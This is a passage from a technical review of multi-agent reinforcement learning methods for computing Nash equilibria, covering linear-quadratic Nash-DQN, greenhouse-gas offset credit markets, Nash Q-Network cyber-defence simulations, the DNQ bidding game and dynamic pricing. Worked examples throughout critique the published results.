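Under these assumptions, the sum of two errors bounds the average gap between the equilibrium values and the values player 1's learned policy achieves against a best response. This gap is a form of exploitability, averaged over many starting situations.

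The algorithmic error comes from stopping after a limited number of rounds. It shrinks by a factor of γ with each round because the zero-sum update is a contraction. With γ = 0.99, this part of the bound takes about 1,300 rounds to fall below a tenth of the largest possible reward.

The second, the statistical error, comes from limited data. It grows in proportion to the number of joint actions, so going from 6 actions per player to 18 makes it nine times larger. More data reduces it, at a rate that depends on how many variables matter. An Atari console has 128 bytes of memory. If the values depend on all of them in a complicated way and are only moderately smooth, halving the error takes about 2¹³⁰ times as much data, which is infeasible. It takes only 64 times as much if the values are built from simpler parts that each depend on only four variables.

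## Continuous actions and a closed-form equilibrium in trading games

All the solvers described so far need a finite list of actions, because each action has its own row or column in a payoff table. A trader who decides how fast to buy or sell can choose any number, so there is no finite table to solve. A designer can divide the range into steps, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in an action, according to *Finding mixed-strategy equilibria of continuous-action games without gradients using randomized policy networks* (2022).

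In *Deep Q-Learning for Nash Equilibria* (2019, published in a finance journal in 2022), Casgrain, Ning and Jaimungal replace the table with a formula that has its equilibrium built in. Their method, linear-quadratic Nash-DQN, extends Hu and Wellman's algorithm but avoids its repeated equilibrium computations, which they call NP-hard in general. Unlike zero-sum Nash-DQN, it allows any number of agents and general-sum rewards.

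### A game with quadratic payoffs

Suppose two firms sell quantities u₁ and u₂ of the same product at a price of 6 − u₁ − u₂. Firm 1 earns u₁(6 − u₁ − u₂) and firm 2 earns u₂(6 − u₁ − u₂).

For any fixed u₂, firm 1's payoff is a parabola in u₁ that peaks at (6 − u₂)/2, so this is its best response. Firm 2's best response is (6 − u₁)/2. At an equilibrium both firms play their best responses, which gives two linear equations:

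2u₁ + u₂ = 6 and u₁ + 2u₂ = 6

The only solution is 2 for each firm. The price is then also 2, and each firm earns 4.

Firm 1's advantage is its payoff minus this equilibrium value of 4. If d₁ = u₁ − 2 and d₂ = u₂ − 2 are the firms' deviations from equilibrium, multiplying out the payoff gives

A₁ = −d₁² − d₁d₂ − 2d₂

The advantage is zero at the equilibrium. If firm 2 stays there, d₂ is 0 and only −d₁² remains, so firm 1 loses by deviating in either direction. The advantage can be positive elsewhere. If both firms cut their quantities to 1.5, each earns 4.5 and has an advantage of 0.5. Either firm could then earn about 5.06 by raising its quantity to 2.25 while the other stays at 1.5.

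### Making the network output the equilibrium

Linear-quadratic Nash-DQN applies the same formula at every state of a Markov game. It splits each agent's Q-value into a state value and an advantage:

Qᵢ(s, u) = Vᵢ(s) + Aᵢ(s, u)

For two agents whose actions are single numbers, agent 1's advantage is

A₁(s, u) = −p d₁² − 2q d₁d₂ − w d₂² + z d₂

where d₁ = u₁ − μ₁(s) and d₂ = u₂ − μ₂(s). Neural networks take the state and output the values, the actions μ₁ and μ₂, and the coefficients p, q, w and z. In the two-firm game, μ₁ and μ₂ are 2, and the coefficients for firm 1 are p = 1, q = 1/2, w = 0 and z = −2.

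The coefficient p must be positive, so the method obtains it by squaring a number the network outputs. When an action has several dimensions, p is a matrix, and a similar construction works. As long as p is positive for every agent, the actions μ form an equilibrium of the estimated stage game, whatever the other outputs are. Training therefore doesn't require an equilibrium solver or even solving the linear equations.

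This idea comes from single-agent learning. In *Continuous Deep Q-Learning with Model-based Acceleration*, Gu, Lillicrap and colleagues (2016) used a quadratic advantage so that the network would output a robot's best action, and they improved on an existing method in simulated control tasks. They acknowledged that the formula is more restrictive than a general network. It restricts only how the advantage depends on the action, since the coefficients can depend on the state in any way the network can represent.

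The formula is also compact. When each of the N agents chooses a single number as its action, the values, equilibrium actions and coefficients total N(N + 1)(N + 2)/2 numbers per state.

| Agents | Payoffs in a table with 5 actions each | Numbers in the quadratic formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 12 |
| 3 | 375 | 30 |
| 5 | 15,625 | 105 |
| 10 | 97,656,250 | 660 |

Many games need even fewer coefficients. If an agent doesn't care which of the others takes a given action, the same coefficients can describe its relation to each of them. With five agents, this reduces the advantage formula from 19 coefficients to 4. If the agents also have the same preferences, they can all share one set of networks. Casgrain and colleagues process each of the other agents' inputs with the same small network and add up the results, so the order of the agents makes no difference. Their simplified formula also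 omits products of two other agents' deviations. The fact that the other agents are interchangeable doesn't alone justify this omission, and including those products would take only one more coefficient.

### Training two networks in turn

The training target for agent i is rᵢ + γVᵢ(s′), and the loss is the squared error, summed over the agents:

Σ [ Vᵢ(s) + Aᵢ(s, u) − rᵢ − γVᵢ(s′) ]²

Suppose the two-firm game is the last step, so there is no future value, and the network's estimates are all correct except firm 1's equilibrium value, which it estimates as 3 instead of 4. The firms explore by playing 3 and 2, and firm 1 earns 3. The network estimates firm 1's advantage as −1, so it predicted a payoff of 3 − 1 = 2. Training on this error of 1 raises the value estimate, so the network can learn the equilibrium's value even when the firms don't play the equilibrium actions.

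One network produces the values and another produces the rest. Each step of training works as follows.

1. Every agent plays its part of μ(s), plus random noise for exploration.
2. The algorithm stores the transition in a replay buffer and draws a random batch, to which it adds the latest transition.
3. It adjusts the value network to reduce the loss, leaving the advantage network unchanged.
4. It adjusts the advantage network, leaving the value network unchanged.

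Casgrain and colleagues describe this as an actor-critic method. They found that the coefficient z, which measures how another agent's deviation affects an agent's payoff, could differ in magnitude from the other coefficients, and this sometimes made the policies inaccurate. They added a penalty on the size of z, which improved performance significantly. However, the penalty pulls z towards zero even in games where it should be large, such as the two-firm game, where z is −2.

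### Five traders and one asset

Casgrain and colleagues tested the method on a simulated electronic market. Five identical agents trade one asset for five hours and can change their trading rates at ten points. The price tends to return to $10, but the agents' combined trades push it up or down. Part of this effect is permanent and proportional to their total trading rate, while another part grows with the square root of that rate and fades over time. Each agent tries to maximise its final cash and pays a penalty on any remaining holdings.

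The state includes the time, the price, the total of all agents' trades so far and the remaining temporary price effect. Each agent's policy also depends on its own holdings, which the other agents cannot see, although the theory assumes that every agent sees the full state.

The quadratic formula fits this market fairly well because trading costs grow with the square of an agent's trading rate, so payoffs tend to curve downwards in its own action. The square-root price effect doesn't fit exactly, so the experiment modestly tests how well the approximation works.

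The benchmark was fictitious play, which used a standard single-agent method for continuous actions to learn each best response. In Casgrain and colleagues' version, one agent learns a best response to the others' latest policy rather than to a mixture of past ones, and all the others then copy that response. This is closer to ordinary self-play. Each round takes about as much computation as fully training linear-quadratic Nash-DQN.

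The two methods learned essentially the same policies. Casgrain and colleagues also had one agent switch to the other method's policy while the remaining four kept theirs. They tested the switch in both directions, averaging rewards over 1,000 simulated markets and repeating this 100 times, and found no statistically significant difference in rewards.

Agreement between two such different methods is good evidence that the policies are close to an equilibrium, because a policy that stops changing under best-response training is approximately a best response to itself. The switching test adds less evidence, since the agent moved between two nearly identical policies. Training a new agent against four frozen ones, as Ding and colleagues did for video games, would have been a much harder test. The experiment also covers only one set of market conditions, so it doesn't support the paper's claim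 that the formula is expressive enough "in most cases".

### Greenhouse gas offset credits

Canadian firms that exceed an emissions limit must pay a penalty for every excess tonne or hand in offset credits. A firm can generate credits by funding projects that reduce or capture emissions, such as collecting methane from landfills, or buy credits from other firms. In *Nash Equilibria in Greenhouse Gas Offset Credit Markets*, Welsh and Jaimungal (2024) modelled this market with two firms. At each combination of time, price and holdings, each firm either trades or generates credits, and a solver finds a Nash equilibrium, possibly a mixed one, of the resulting 2 × 2 game. They note that adding more firms would cause computational problems.

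Welsh, Grover and Jaimungal (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Greenhouse Gas Offset Credit Markets*, used linear-quadratic Nash-DQN to extend the model to four and eight firms. Each firm chooses a trading rate and a probability of generating credits. Because the firm randomises between generating and not generating, its action is a continuous probability, which the method can handle.

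The simulated market runs for two one-year periods of 24 steps each. The price follows a random process, falls whenever firms generate credits, and returns to the $50 penalty at the end of each period. To keep purchases and sales roughly equal, Welsh and colleagues add a term to the training loss that penalises any imbalance. This term isn't part of the firms' rewards, so it can push a firm away from its most profitable trading rate.

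In the four-firm experiment, each firm needs 25 credits per period. A firm that does nothing pays 2 × 25 × $50 = $2,500. Generating a credit costs every firm $50, but larger firms can generate more at a time. After 20,000 training iterations, Welsh and colleagues simulated the market 10,000 times and obtained these averages.

| Firm | Credits per project | Credits generated | Net credits bought | Total cost |
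|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 48.68 | −28.82 | $2,092 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 12.79 | $2,132 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 16.02 | $2,023 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 24.00 | 0.18 | $1,932 |

Every firm paid less than $2,500, and the credits covered 36 per cent of the excess emissions. With eight firms, credits covered 63 per cent, and the reported costs were 13 to 44 per cent lower than the cost of doing nothing. Welsh and colleagues conclude that active firms save money and that regulators could use the method to test market rules. The parameters are illustrative, because the new federal market had produced too little data to calibrate them.

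The savings are hard to reconcile with the rules of the market. Generating a credit costs $50 and avoids a $50 penalty, so it saves nothing by itself, and trades between firms only move money from one to another. If purchases and sales balanced at every step, the four firms together could not pay less than $10,000, yet their reported costs total $8,179. Firm 4 spent $1,200 on credits that avoided $1,200 in penalties, and its purchases and sales almost cancelled out. It should have paid close to $2,500, unless it made more than $550 by selling credits for more than it paid. In Welsh and Jaimungal's two-firm model, where generating a credit also cost as much as the penalty, the equilibrium saved each firm less than 1 per cent.

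The likely explanation is double counting. A firm pays the penalty only at the end of a period, which slows learning, so Welsh and colleagues rewrote the reward to count each credit when the firm acquires it. Their formula counts a credit from the first period against the penalties of both periods, even though the firm hands it in at the end of the first. Firm 4 generated credits at every step, 12 in each period. Counting the first 12 twice would reduce its apparent cost by $600, to $1,900, close to the reported $1,932. If the firms together acquired half their credits in the first period, double counting would create apparent savings of about $1,820, close to the reported total of $1,821.

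The same formula suggests that the firms didn't reach an equilibrium. In the first period, it rewards a firm with $100 for each credit it generates at a cost of $50, as long as the firm has fewer than 25. Firms 2 and 3 never reached 25 on average, so they would have gained by generating credits, but they generated none. (Welsh and colleagues write that all four firms generated credits, which contradicts their own results.)

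The quadratic formula may be part of the problem. A firm's expected payoff is a straight line in its own probability of generating credits, because it is an average of two outcomes weighted by that probability. The best probability is therefore 0 or 1, unless the firm is indifferent. But the formula requires a curve with a peak, so the network has to approximate the line with a curve. Firm 1 and all four firms that generated credits in the eight-firm experiment did so in 49 to 52 per cent of steps. These rates are suspiciously close to 50 per cent, which is roughly what the network's output for this action would be before training.

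Limits on the actions can also slow training. The network keeps probabilities between 0 and 1, and trading rates within fixed bounds, by passing its outputs through functions that flatten out near the limits. Training hardly moves an output once it reaches the flat part, which could explain why some firms stayed at exactly zero. *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure* (2026) avoids this problem in a single-agent quadratic method by leaving the peak unrestricted and clipping the action to its limits only during evaluation.

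### Games with several equilibria

A stage game can have more than one equilibrium even when each agent's payoff is concave (curves downwards) in its own action, although Casgrain and colleagues say that this concavity makes the equilibrium unique. Suppose two agents each choose a number and both receive −(u₁ − u₂)². Each payoff is concave in the agent's own action, but any pair of equal numbers is an equilibrium. This is a continuous version of the left-right game, and the quadratic formula can represent it exactly with μ at any of those pairs. Training will settle on one of them, perhaps a different one in each run, so agents that train separately may not match, though agents that share the trained networks still will.

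A game with many stages can have several equilibria even when a single stage on its own has only one. This can happen in linear-quadratic games, where the state changes linearly and costs are quadratic. For games with a fixed number of steps, *Bridging Finite and Infinite-Horizon Nash Equilibria in Linear Quadratic Games* (2025) gives an exact test for uniqueness. The equilibrium in strategies that depend on the current state is unique only if the linear equations for the agents' best responses have a single solution at every step. For games without a fixed end, *Characterization and Computation of Feedback Nash Equilibria* (2026) presents a method for finding all such equilibria when the state is a single number, since even these games can have more than one. *On finite-horizon approximation of an infinite-horizon feedback Nash equilibrium* (2025) constructs a game with infinitely many.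 Linear-quadratic Nash-DQN outputs only one action per agent in each state and does not indicate when other actions would also be in equilibrium.

### Games that need randomness

Restricting players to deterministic actions is a more serious limitation in games of conflict. Suppose a searcher and a hider each pick a point between −1 and 1. The hider earns the square of the distance between them, and the searcher loses the same amount. A hider who can predict the searcher's position goes to the end farther from it, and a searcher who can predict the hider's position goes there too. In equilibrium, the searcher picks 0 and the hider picks either end with equal probability, so the hider earns 1.

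Both payoffs are quadratic, but the hider's curves upwards in its own action, which violates the requirement that p be positive. The network would have to represent the hider's payoff with a single peak, and any point it chose for the peak would be a bad place to hide. Using a probability as the action, as in the offset market, would work if the hider could use only the two ends, but the designer would have to know this in advance.

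The single-agent method doesn't have this weakness, because a single agent that sees the full state always has a best policy that doesn't randomise. It can still suffer if the true Q-values have several peaks. Korkmaz, Bhuwania and colleagues (2025) argue in *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions* that this limits the practical use of quadratic formulas. Their network proposes a set of actions with a value for each, and interpolates between them so that the highest value is always at one of the proposed actions. The interpolated function can have many peaks, and the method performed about as well as leading methods on standard control tasks. It wouldn't directly solve a game, though, because in an equilibrium the agents' actions are best responses to each other, and the highest point of one agent's Q-function need not be an equilibrium.

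*Reinforcement Learning for Finite Space Mean-Field Type Games* (2024) lists linear-quadratic Nash-DQN among a few special cases in which Nash Q-learning has been extended to continuous spaces. Methods that allow randomized strategies in more general continuous games mostly do without a closed-form equilibrium. One approach feeds random noise into a policy network along with the observation, so that the same situation can lead to different actions. *Solving Infinite-Player Games with Player-to-Strategy Networks* (2025) uses this technique and calls the ability to represent mixed strategies crucial for games without a deterministic equilibrium. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026) instead represents a strategy as a mixture of several bell curves and trains it directly for two-player zero-sum games, including versions of poker with continuous bet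 sizes. A mixture of two narrow curves, one near each end, could approximate the hider's equilibrium strategy.

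## Policies trained to copy a solver in cyber defence and bidding

Linear-quadratic Nash-DQN avoids the solver by restricting payoffs to a formula. Another option is to keep the solver during training and train a separate network to copy its answers. After training, an agent needs only its own network, so it can act without solving the game or seeing everything that defines it. This is useful in cyber defence, where a defender can't see what the attacker has discovered, and in auctions, where bidders rarely know each other's budgets.

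Qintong Xie, Edward Koh, Xavier Cadet and Peter Chin of Dartmouth College built two systems of this kind. In both, a central network, the critic, receives information from all the agents and estimates the payoffs of their joint actions. A solver finds equilibria of the stage games defined by these payoffs, and each agent's policy network learns to reproduce that agent's part of the equilibria using only its own observations.

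### The Nash Q-Network

*Nash Q-Network for Multi-Agent Cybersecurity Simulation* (Xie, Koh and colleagues, 2025) treats network defence as a zero-sum game between a defender, Blue, and an attacker, Red. The critic takes both agents' observations and outputs a matrix of Blue's Q-values, with one entry for each pair of actions. Training repeats three phases.

1. Blue and Red play each other in many copies of the simulator at once, drawing actions from their current policies.
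2. The critic trains on the resulting transitions.
3. At each sampled state, the solver finds an equilibrium (σ₁, σ₂) of the critic's matrix, and each policy network moves towards its own half.

The policy networks learn by minimising the cross-entropy

−Σ σᵢ(a) log πᵢ(a | sᵢ)

where sᵢ is what agent i observes and the sum runs over its actions. The loss is lowest when the policy gives every action the same probability as the solver does. If the solver returns probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, a policy that plays both actions equally often has a loss of 0.69, and an exact copy has a loss of 0.64.

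The critic's training target is

r + γ Σ π₁(a₁′) π₂(a₂′) Q(s′, a₁′, a₂′)

with the sum over joint actions. Unlike the earlier methods, this one doesn't use the equilibrium value of the next state. It uses the average value under the policies that the agents currently follow. The 2 × 2 matrix from the discussion of zero-sum Nash-DQN, with 3 and −1 in the top row and −1 and 1 in the bottom row, has an equilibrium value of 1/3. If both players currently choose their first action 90 per cent of the time, the average is 2.26. With a reward of 0 and a discount factor of 0.99, the target is then 2.24 instead of 0.33.

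### The case for averaging, and its price

Xie and colleagues give two reasons for this choice. Equilibria can change sharply early in training, when the critic's estimates are poor, and averaging over the current policies reduces the variance of the targets.

Averaging cancels some of the critic's errors. If the policies spread their probability evenly over 100 joint actions and the errors are independent, the average typically has a tenth of the error of one entry. If both agents play a single action at equilibrium, the value comes from one entry, so none of that entry's error is averaged out.

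The argument about sharp changes is weaker. The equilibrium strategy may change sharply, but the target uses only the equilibrium value, which in a zero-sum game changes by no more than the payoffs do. The averaged target changes whenever either policy changes, even if the critic's estimates stay the same. This brings back part of the non-stationarity that equilibrium targets were meant to remove.

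It also removes the guarantee of convergence. Estimating the value of the current policies and then solving the resulting stage game is an old procedure that Ren, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothing Policy Iteration for Zero-sum Markov Games*, call naive policy iteration. It is often fast in practice but can cycle forever, as in this one-state game. The discount factor is 0.75, and each cell gives player 1's reward.

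| | Player 2's first action | Player 2's second action |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1's first action** | 3 | 6, and the game ends with probability 2/3 |
| **Player 1's second action** | 2 | 1 |

Suppose the current estimate of the state's value is 4. Adding the discounted future to each reward gives a stage game with 6 and 7 in the top row and 5 and 4 in the bottom row. In equilibrium, both players choose their first action. If they do so forever, player 1 gets 3 / (1 − 0.75) = 12. With 12 as the new estimate, the top row becomes 12 and 9, the bottom row becomes 11 and 10, and both players switch to their second action. Playing that forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4, so the estimate returns to 4 and the cycle repeats. The true value is 8, with player 1 choosing its first action and player 2 its second, a combination the procedure never reaches. Equilibrium targets do reach it, moving the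 estimate from 4 to 6, 7.5, 7.875 and so on towards 8.

The Nash Q-Network changes its policies gradually, and its critic never fully catches up with them, which may dampen such cycles. The example therefore shows only that the method isn't guaranteed to succeed. In *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs*, Badger, Huang and Petrik (2025) list several incorrect published proofs that similar shortcuts converge, and they show that a well-known fix from 1991 can also loop forever. Their variant adds a correction step and always converges, but it requires knowing the rules of the game.

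### One scripted attacker

Xie and colleagues tested the Nash Q-Network on the second CAGE Challenge, a public competition to build an automatic defender for a simulated company network. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes the task. The attacker, Red, starts with full control of one user's computer and tries to reach a server that keeps a factory running. The defender, Blue, has 145 actions, including analysing a machine, setting up a decoy service on it, and restoring it to a clean state. The best possible score is 0. At every step, Blue loses 0.1 for each additional ordinary machine Red controls and 1 for each server Red controls, plus 1 if Blue restores a machine and 10 if Red disrupts the factory server.

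Blue and Red trained against each other for 1,000 epochs. The researchers then tested Blue against B-line, a scripted attacker that already knows the network and takes the shortest route to the factory server. The test ran for 200 epochs, each with 64 episodes of 1,000 steps. Blue's final reward was −5662.69, with a standard deviation of 4349.63 across episodes. B-line disrupted the server an average of 107.1 times per episode, with a range of 0 to 539.

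The rising count of disruptions means a worse defence, because only Red can take this action under Xie and colleagues' own definition. They nevertheless present it as a sign of Blue's "growing offensive effectiveness". Disruptions account for about 1,070 of the points lost, and restoring machines can account for at most 1,000. If the experiment kept the challenge's reward formula, the remaining 3,600 points must come from machines under Red's control, and Red must have held several servers for much of the average episode.

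According to the paper, its policies consistently outperform a heuristic baseline, but it gives no score for such a baseline. *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) reports scores against B-line in 100-step episodes, which allow a rough comparison.

| Defender | Reward | Steps | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −1,134 | 100 | −11.3 |
| Acts at random | −727 | 100 | −7.3 |
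| Nash Q-Network | −5,663 | 1,000 | −5.7 |
| Simple rule that only restores machines | −184 | 100 | −1.8 |
| Standard single-agent learner | −30 | 100 | −0.3 |
| Wolk and colleagues' best entry | −11.5 | 100 | −0.1 |

Per step, the Nash Q-Network lost about three times as much as the simple rule. Differences between versions of the simulator might explain the gap. Xie and colleagues used a modified version, and *CybORG++* (2024) documents bugs in the original, including defender actions that don't work as intended and penalties that only some kinds of attack trigger reliably. Longer episodes probably don't explain the gap, because the rule and the standard learner each lost nearly the same amount per step in episodes of 30, 50 and 100 steps.

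Even an excellent score would be weak evidence of equilibrium play. A score below the game's equilibrium value against any one attacker would prove that Blue's strategy isn't an equilibrium strategy, but a score above it wouldn't prove that it is, because another attacker might do far more damage. In the fourth CAGE Challenge, a leading defender scored −187 against the standard scripted attacker and −1,116 against one that concentrates on causing damage (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026, *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*).

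Blue's progress during training is no better evidence. Its average reward rose by about 3.8 per epoch, but it was then playing against the learning Red agent, and in a zero-sum game Blue's reward also rises when Red gets worse.

The missing test is to freeze Blue and train a new attacker against it, as Ding and colleagues did for video games. In cyber defence, *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) already uses a measure of this kind, exploitability, to judge strategies in two other simulators.

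### What a copy loses by seeing less

Xie and colleagues say that separating the policies from the critic handles partial observability effectively. The separation lets Blue act on its own observations, but copying the solver works less well when the solver's answer depends on something Blue can't observe.

Suppose Red has taken over machine A or machine B, each with equal probability, and Blue has received no alert. Blue's reward is 10 for restoring the right machine, −10 for restoring the wrong one, and 6 for analysing both first. The critic's input includes Red's observation, which reveals the machine, so the solver always recommends restoring the right one. Blue's policy network receives the same input in both cases, so its loss is lowest when it restores each machine half the time, for an average reward of 0. Analysing would give a reward of 6, but the solver never recommends it because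 the critic's input already includes the information analysis would provide.

This is a general problem with learning from a better-informed teacher. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) notes that, in the single-agent case, the student can learn only the average of the teacher's actions. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) proves that the resulting policy can be worse than the best policy for the student's own observations, even in a problem with one step, two states and two actions. Neither more training data nor a different measure of the difference between student and teacher helps.

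### DNQ and its two critics

The second system extends the design to more than two agents. *DNQ* (Xie, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tests it on a five-turn bidding game. Each agent starts with a random whole-number budget of up to 10, or up to 15 in the four-agent game. All agents bid at once each turn. The highest bidder pays its bid and earns a reward of 1, and ties are broken at random. The critic receives every agent's remaining budget. A policy network receives only its own agent's budget, along with all the bids and outcomes of the previous turn.

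DNQ comes in two versions. The exact critic outputs every agent's payoff for every combination of bids. Its loss is the squared error

(1/N) Σ [ Qᵢ(s, a) − rᵢ ]²

summed over the N agents and averaged over the sampled turns. The solver goes through all the combinations to find the pure equilibria. If it finds several, agent i's target gives each bid a probability equal to the share of those equilibria in which agent i makes that bid. If it finds none, the policy networks get no target for that state.

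The pairwise critic outputs one matrix for each pair of agents, as if the two were playing a zero-sum game of their own. Its loss is

Σ [ Qᵢⱼ(s, aᵢ, aⱼ) − yᵢⱼ ]²

summed over the pairs, where yᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i won the turn, −1 if agent j won, and 0 if some other agent did. The solver finds an equilibrium of each matrix separately. Agent i's target is then the average of its strategies against the others:

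σ̄ᵢ(a) = Σ σᵢⱼ(a) / (N − 1)

with the sum over the other agents j. In both versions, the policy networks minimise the Kullback-Leibler divergence from these targets. This differs from the cross-entropy above only by a term that doesn't depend on the policy, so it leads to the same training.

If each of N agents has A possible bids, the exact critic needs N × Aᴺ outputs, while the pairwise critic needs A² outputs for each of the N(N − 1)/2 pairs.

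| Agents | Possible bids each | Exact critic's outputs | Pairwise critic's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 3 × 11³ = 3,993 | 3 × 11² = 363 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 × 16⁴ = 262,144 | 6 × 16² = 1,536 |
| 10 | 16 | about 11 trillion | 45 × 16² = 11,520 |

### Twenty hours against forty minutes

The exact version took about three times as long as the pairwise version over 300 epochs with three agents, and the difference was much larger with four.

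| Four agents | Exact | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 87 | 200 |
| Training time | about 20 hours | about 40 minutes |
| Time per epoch | 13.8 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Critic loss, start to end | 0.41 to 0.13 | 0.65 to 0.10 |

Xie and colleagues say the exact version takes roughly 30 times as long, based on total times. Per epoch, it took about 69 times as long.

Some of this gap may come from the program rather than the method. Four agents with 16 bids each have 65,536 combinations of bids. A solver can find all the pure equilibria by marking each agent's best replies, as Adams and colleagues' solver did for two agents. That takes about half a million simple operations, which an ordinary computer can do in milliseconds. A faster search would help with four agents but not with ten, because the table itself would be far too large.

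The two critics' losses aren't on the same scale because the critics predict different quantities, although the paper treats a lower loss as a sign that a critic represents the game more faithfully. With four agents, always predicting a 1/4 chance of winning would give the exact critic a loss of 0.19. Its final loss of 0.13 is only about 30 per cent lower, even though it just had to learn that the highest bid wins. Always predicting 0 would give the pairwise critic a loss of 0.5, assuming that the loss is an average over pairs, as its starting value suggests. The pairwise critic's final loss of 0.10 is 80 per cent lower. The exact critic had apparently learned less about its task in 20 hours than the pairwise critic had in 40 minutes.

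This makes the pairwise version look better than Xie and colleagues claim, at least as a predictor. However, the four-agent result comes from one run that they call representative, while the two- and three-agent results are averages over three runs.

### When pairs don't add up

Averaging the solutions of pairwise games does not always give an equilibrium of the whole game, because an agent makes one bid against all its rivals at once. Suppose agent 1 can choose A, B or C, and its total payoff is the sum of its payoffs against two rivals that each have only one action.

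| Agent 1's action | Against agent 2 | Against agent 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| B | −4 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The solution of the game against agent 2 is A, and the solution against agent 3 is B. DNQ would train agent 1 to play each half the time, for an average of 0. C is the best action overall, but it gets a probability of zero because it is second best in each game.

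This flaw is fixable at little cost. A game made up of pairwise games is called a polymatrix game. In an equilibrium of one, as *Finding Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Games with Payoff Uncertainty* (2020) defines it, each player has a single strategy that is best against the sum of its pairwise payoffs. If the payoffs of all players add up to zero, a single linear program finds such an equilibrium. *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (2023) describes the program, which in DNQ's notation is

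minimise Σ vᵢ, subject to vᵢ ≥ Σ πⱼ(b) Qᵢⱼ(s, a, b) for every agent i and action a

where the first sum runs over the agents, and the second over agent i's rivals j and their actions b. Each vᵢ is at least what agent i could earn from its best reply, and the total falls to zero only when everyone is already playing a best reply. For four agents with 16 bids each, the program has just 68 unknowns. DNQ could therefore keep its small critic and replace the six separate solutions with one joint solution.

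A more basic problem would remain, because the outcome for any two agents also depends on the other agents' bids. Suppose agent 1 bids 5 and agent 2 bids 3. If agent 3 bids less than 5, agent 1 wins and the pairwise target is 1. If agent 3 bids more than 5, the target is 0. The matrix for agents 1 and 2 doesn't include agent 3's bid, so the critic can only learn an average over agent 3's recent behaviour. That average shifts as agent 3 learns, so the pairwise critic has the same difficulty with non-stationarity from third parties as an independent learner.

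The exact version has an averaging problem too. In the earlier game, both agents earn 4 for playing A together and 2 for playing B together. If they follow the average of the two pure equilibria, each plays A and B equally often. Against a partner who does this, A earns 2 on average and B earns 1, so either agent would do better by always playing A. The average of several equilibria is itself an equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game, but not in general.

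### Spending as a measure of success

DNQ trains both critics to predict the result of the current turn, with no next-state value in the target. Neither critic therefore estimates Q-values in the usual sense, despite the "Q-network" in DNQ's name. As a result, the stage games leave out the main difficulty of the bidding game, which is that money spent now isn't available later.

Within a single turn, an agent can't do worse by raising its bid, since winning is worth 1 at any price, so bidding the whole budget is always an equilibrium of the one-turn game. Suppose agent 1 has 10, agent 2 has 6, and both follow this strategy. Agent 1 wins the first turn with a bid of 10, agent 2 wins the second with 6, and they split the other three turns by chance, so each wins 2.5 turns on average. Agent 1 could do much better by bidding 0 on the first turn. Agent 2 would then spend its 6, and agent 1 could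 win the remaining four turns with bids of 1.

Xie and colleagues measure behaviour mainly by the share of the budget that agents spend, and interpret high spending as a sign of "active and effective bidding policies". In the example, the agent that spent its whole budget of 10 won 2.5 turns, but would have won 4 by spending only 4. High spending shows that the policies learned to win the current turn, but not that they bid well over five turns.

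The paper's other behavioural measure is entropy, which is low when a policy concentrates on a few actions. The pairwise version reached lower entropy, which the paper interprets as more decisive bidding. But the difference may come from how the two versions compute their targets. If agent 1 has 10 and agent 2 has 6, any bid from 7 to 10 wins for agent 1, and every such bid belongs to some equilibrium. The exact version averages over all of them, so it trains agent 1 to choose at random among four bids. A linear program solver typically returns just one of these bids, so its target has zero entropy but is no better.

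Neither measure can replace exploitability. Average reward wouldn't help either, because exactly one agent wins each turn, so the average across N agents is always 1/N. A direct test would be to freeze all but one of the policies and train the remaining agent to win as many of the five turns as possible. If the frozen policies usually bid the whole budget, that agent should learn to wait quite easily.

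### Price-setting firms with a learned solver

An approximate solver is harder to check when the training target includes future rewards, as in the earlier pricing system from Liu (2022), *Approximate Nash Equilibrium Learning for n-Player Markov Games in Dynamic Pricing*. In this system, a network learns to predict the solver's output from the state, and its predictions also help compute the training targets. Liu applied the system to three and five identical firms selling the same product online. Each firm chooses among ten prices, giving 1,000 joint actions with three firms and 100,000 with five. Cheaper firms attract more customers, but not all of them, and demand depends on both current prices and a reference price, roughly the average price at the previous step.

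Liu's solver is a general-purpose optimiser. It proposes probabilities for all the firms' prices, estimates how much a firm could gain by deviating, and searches for the proposal that minimises this gain. One network learns to predict the gain from the probabilities, a second (the Nash Policy Net) learns to predict the best proposal from the reference price, and a third estimates Q-values. All the firms see the full state, so the copying problem from the cyber-defence example doesn't arise.

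Training lasted 40 episodes of up to 30 steps. Liu compared the firms' average rewards with a theoretical band in which no firm can gain more than 0.0001 by changing its price alone. The rewards settled in or near the band, though they sometimes left it. Firms that used ordinary Q-learning without an equilibrium calculation generally earned less, which Liu attributes to excessive price competition.

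Rewards inside the band are weaker evidence than they appear, because different sets of prices can produce the same average reward, even sets where a firm would want to change its price. The search was also very small, since the settings allow the optimiser at most 10 evaluations, while a proposal for five firms consists of 50 probabilities.

The formula for the next state's value also has a problem. It uses the highest product of Q-value and probability among the joint actions, rather than the probability-weighted average of their Q-values. Suppose three firms each choose between two prices with equal probability, and every combination is worth 10. The state is worth 10, but each of the eight combinations has a probability of 1/8, so the formula gives 1.25. The estimated gain from deviating uses the same formula, so a firm can appear to gain just by randomising less. If firm 1 always chose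 the first price, the formula would give 2.5, although the firm's actual payoff would still be 10.

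## Mean field Q-learning for large populations

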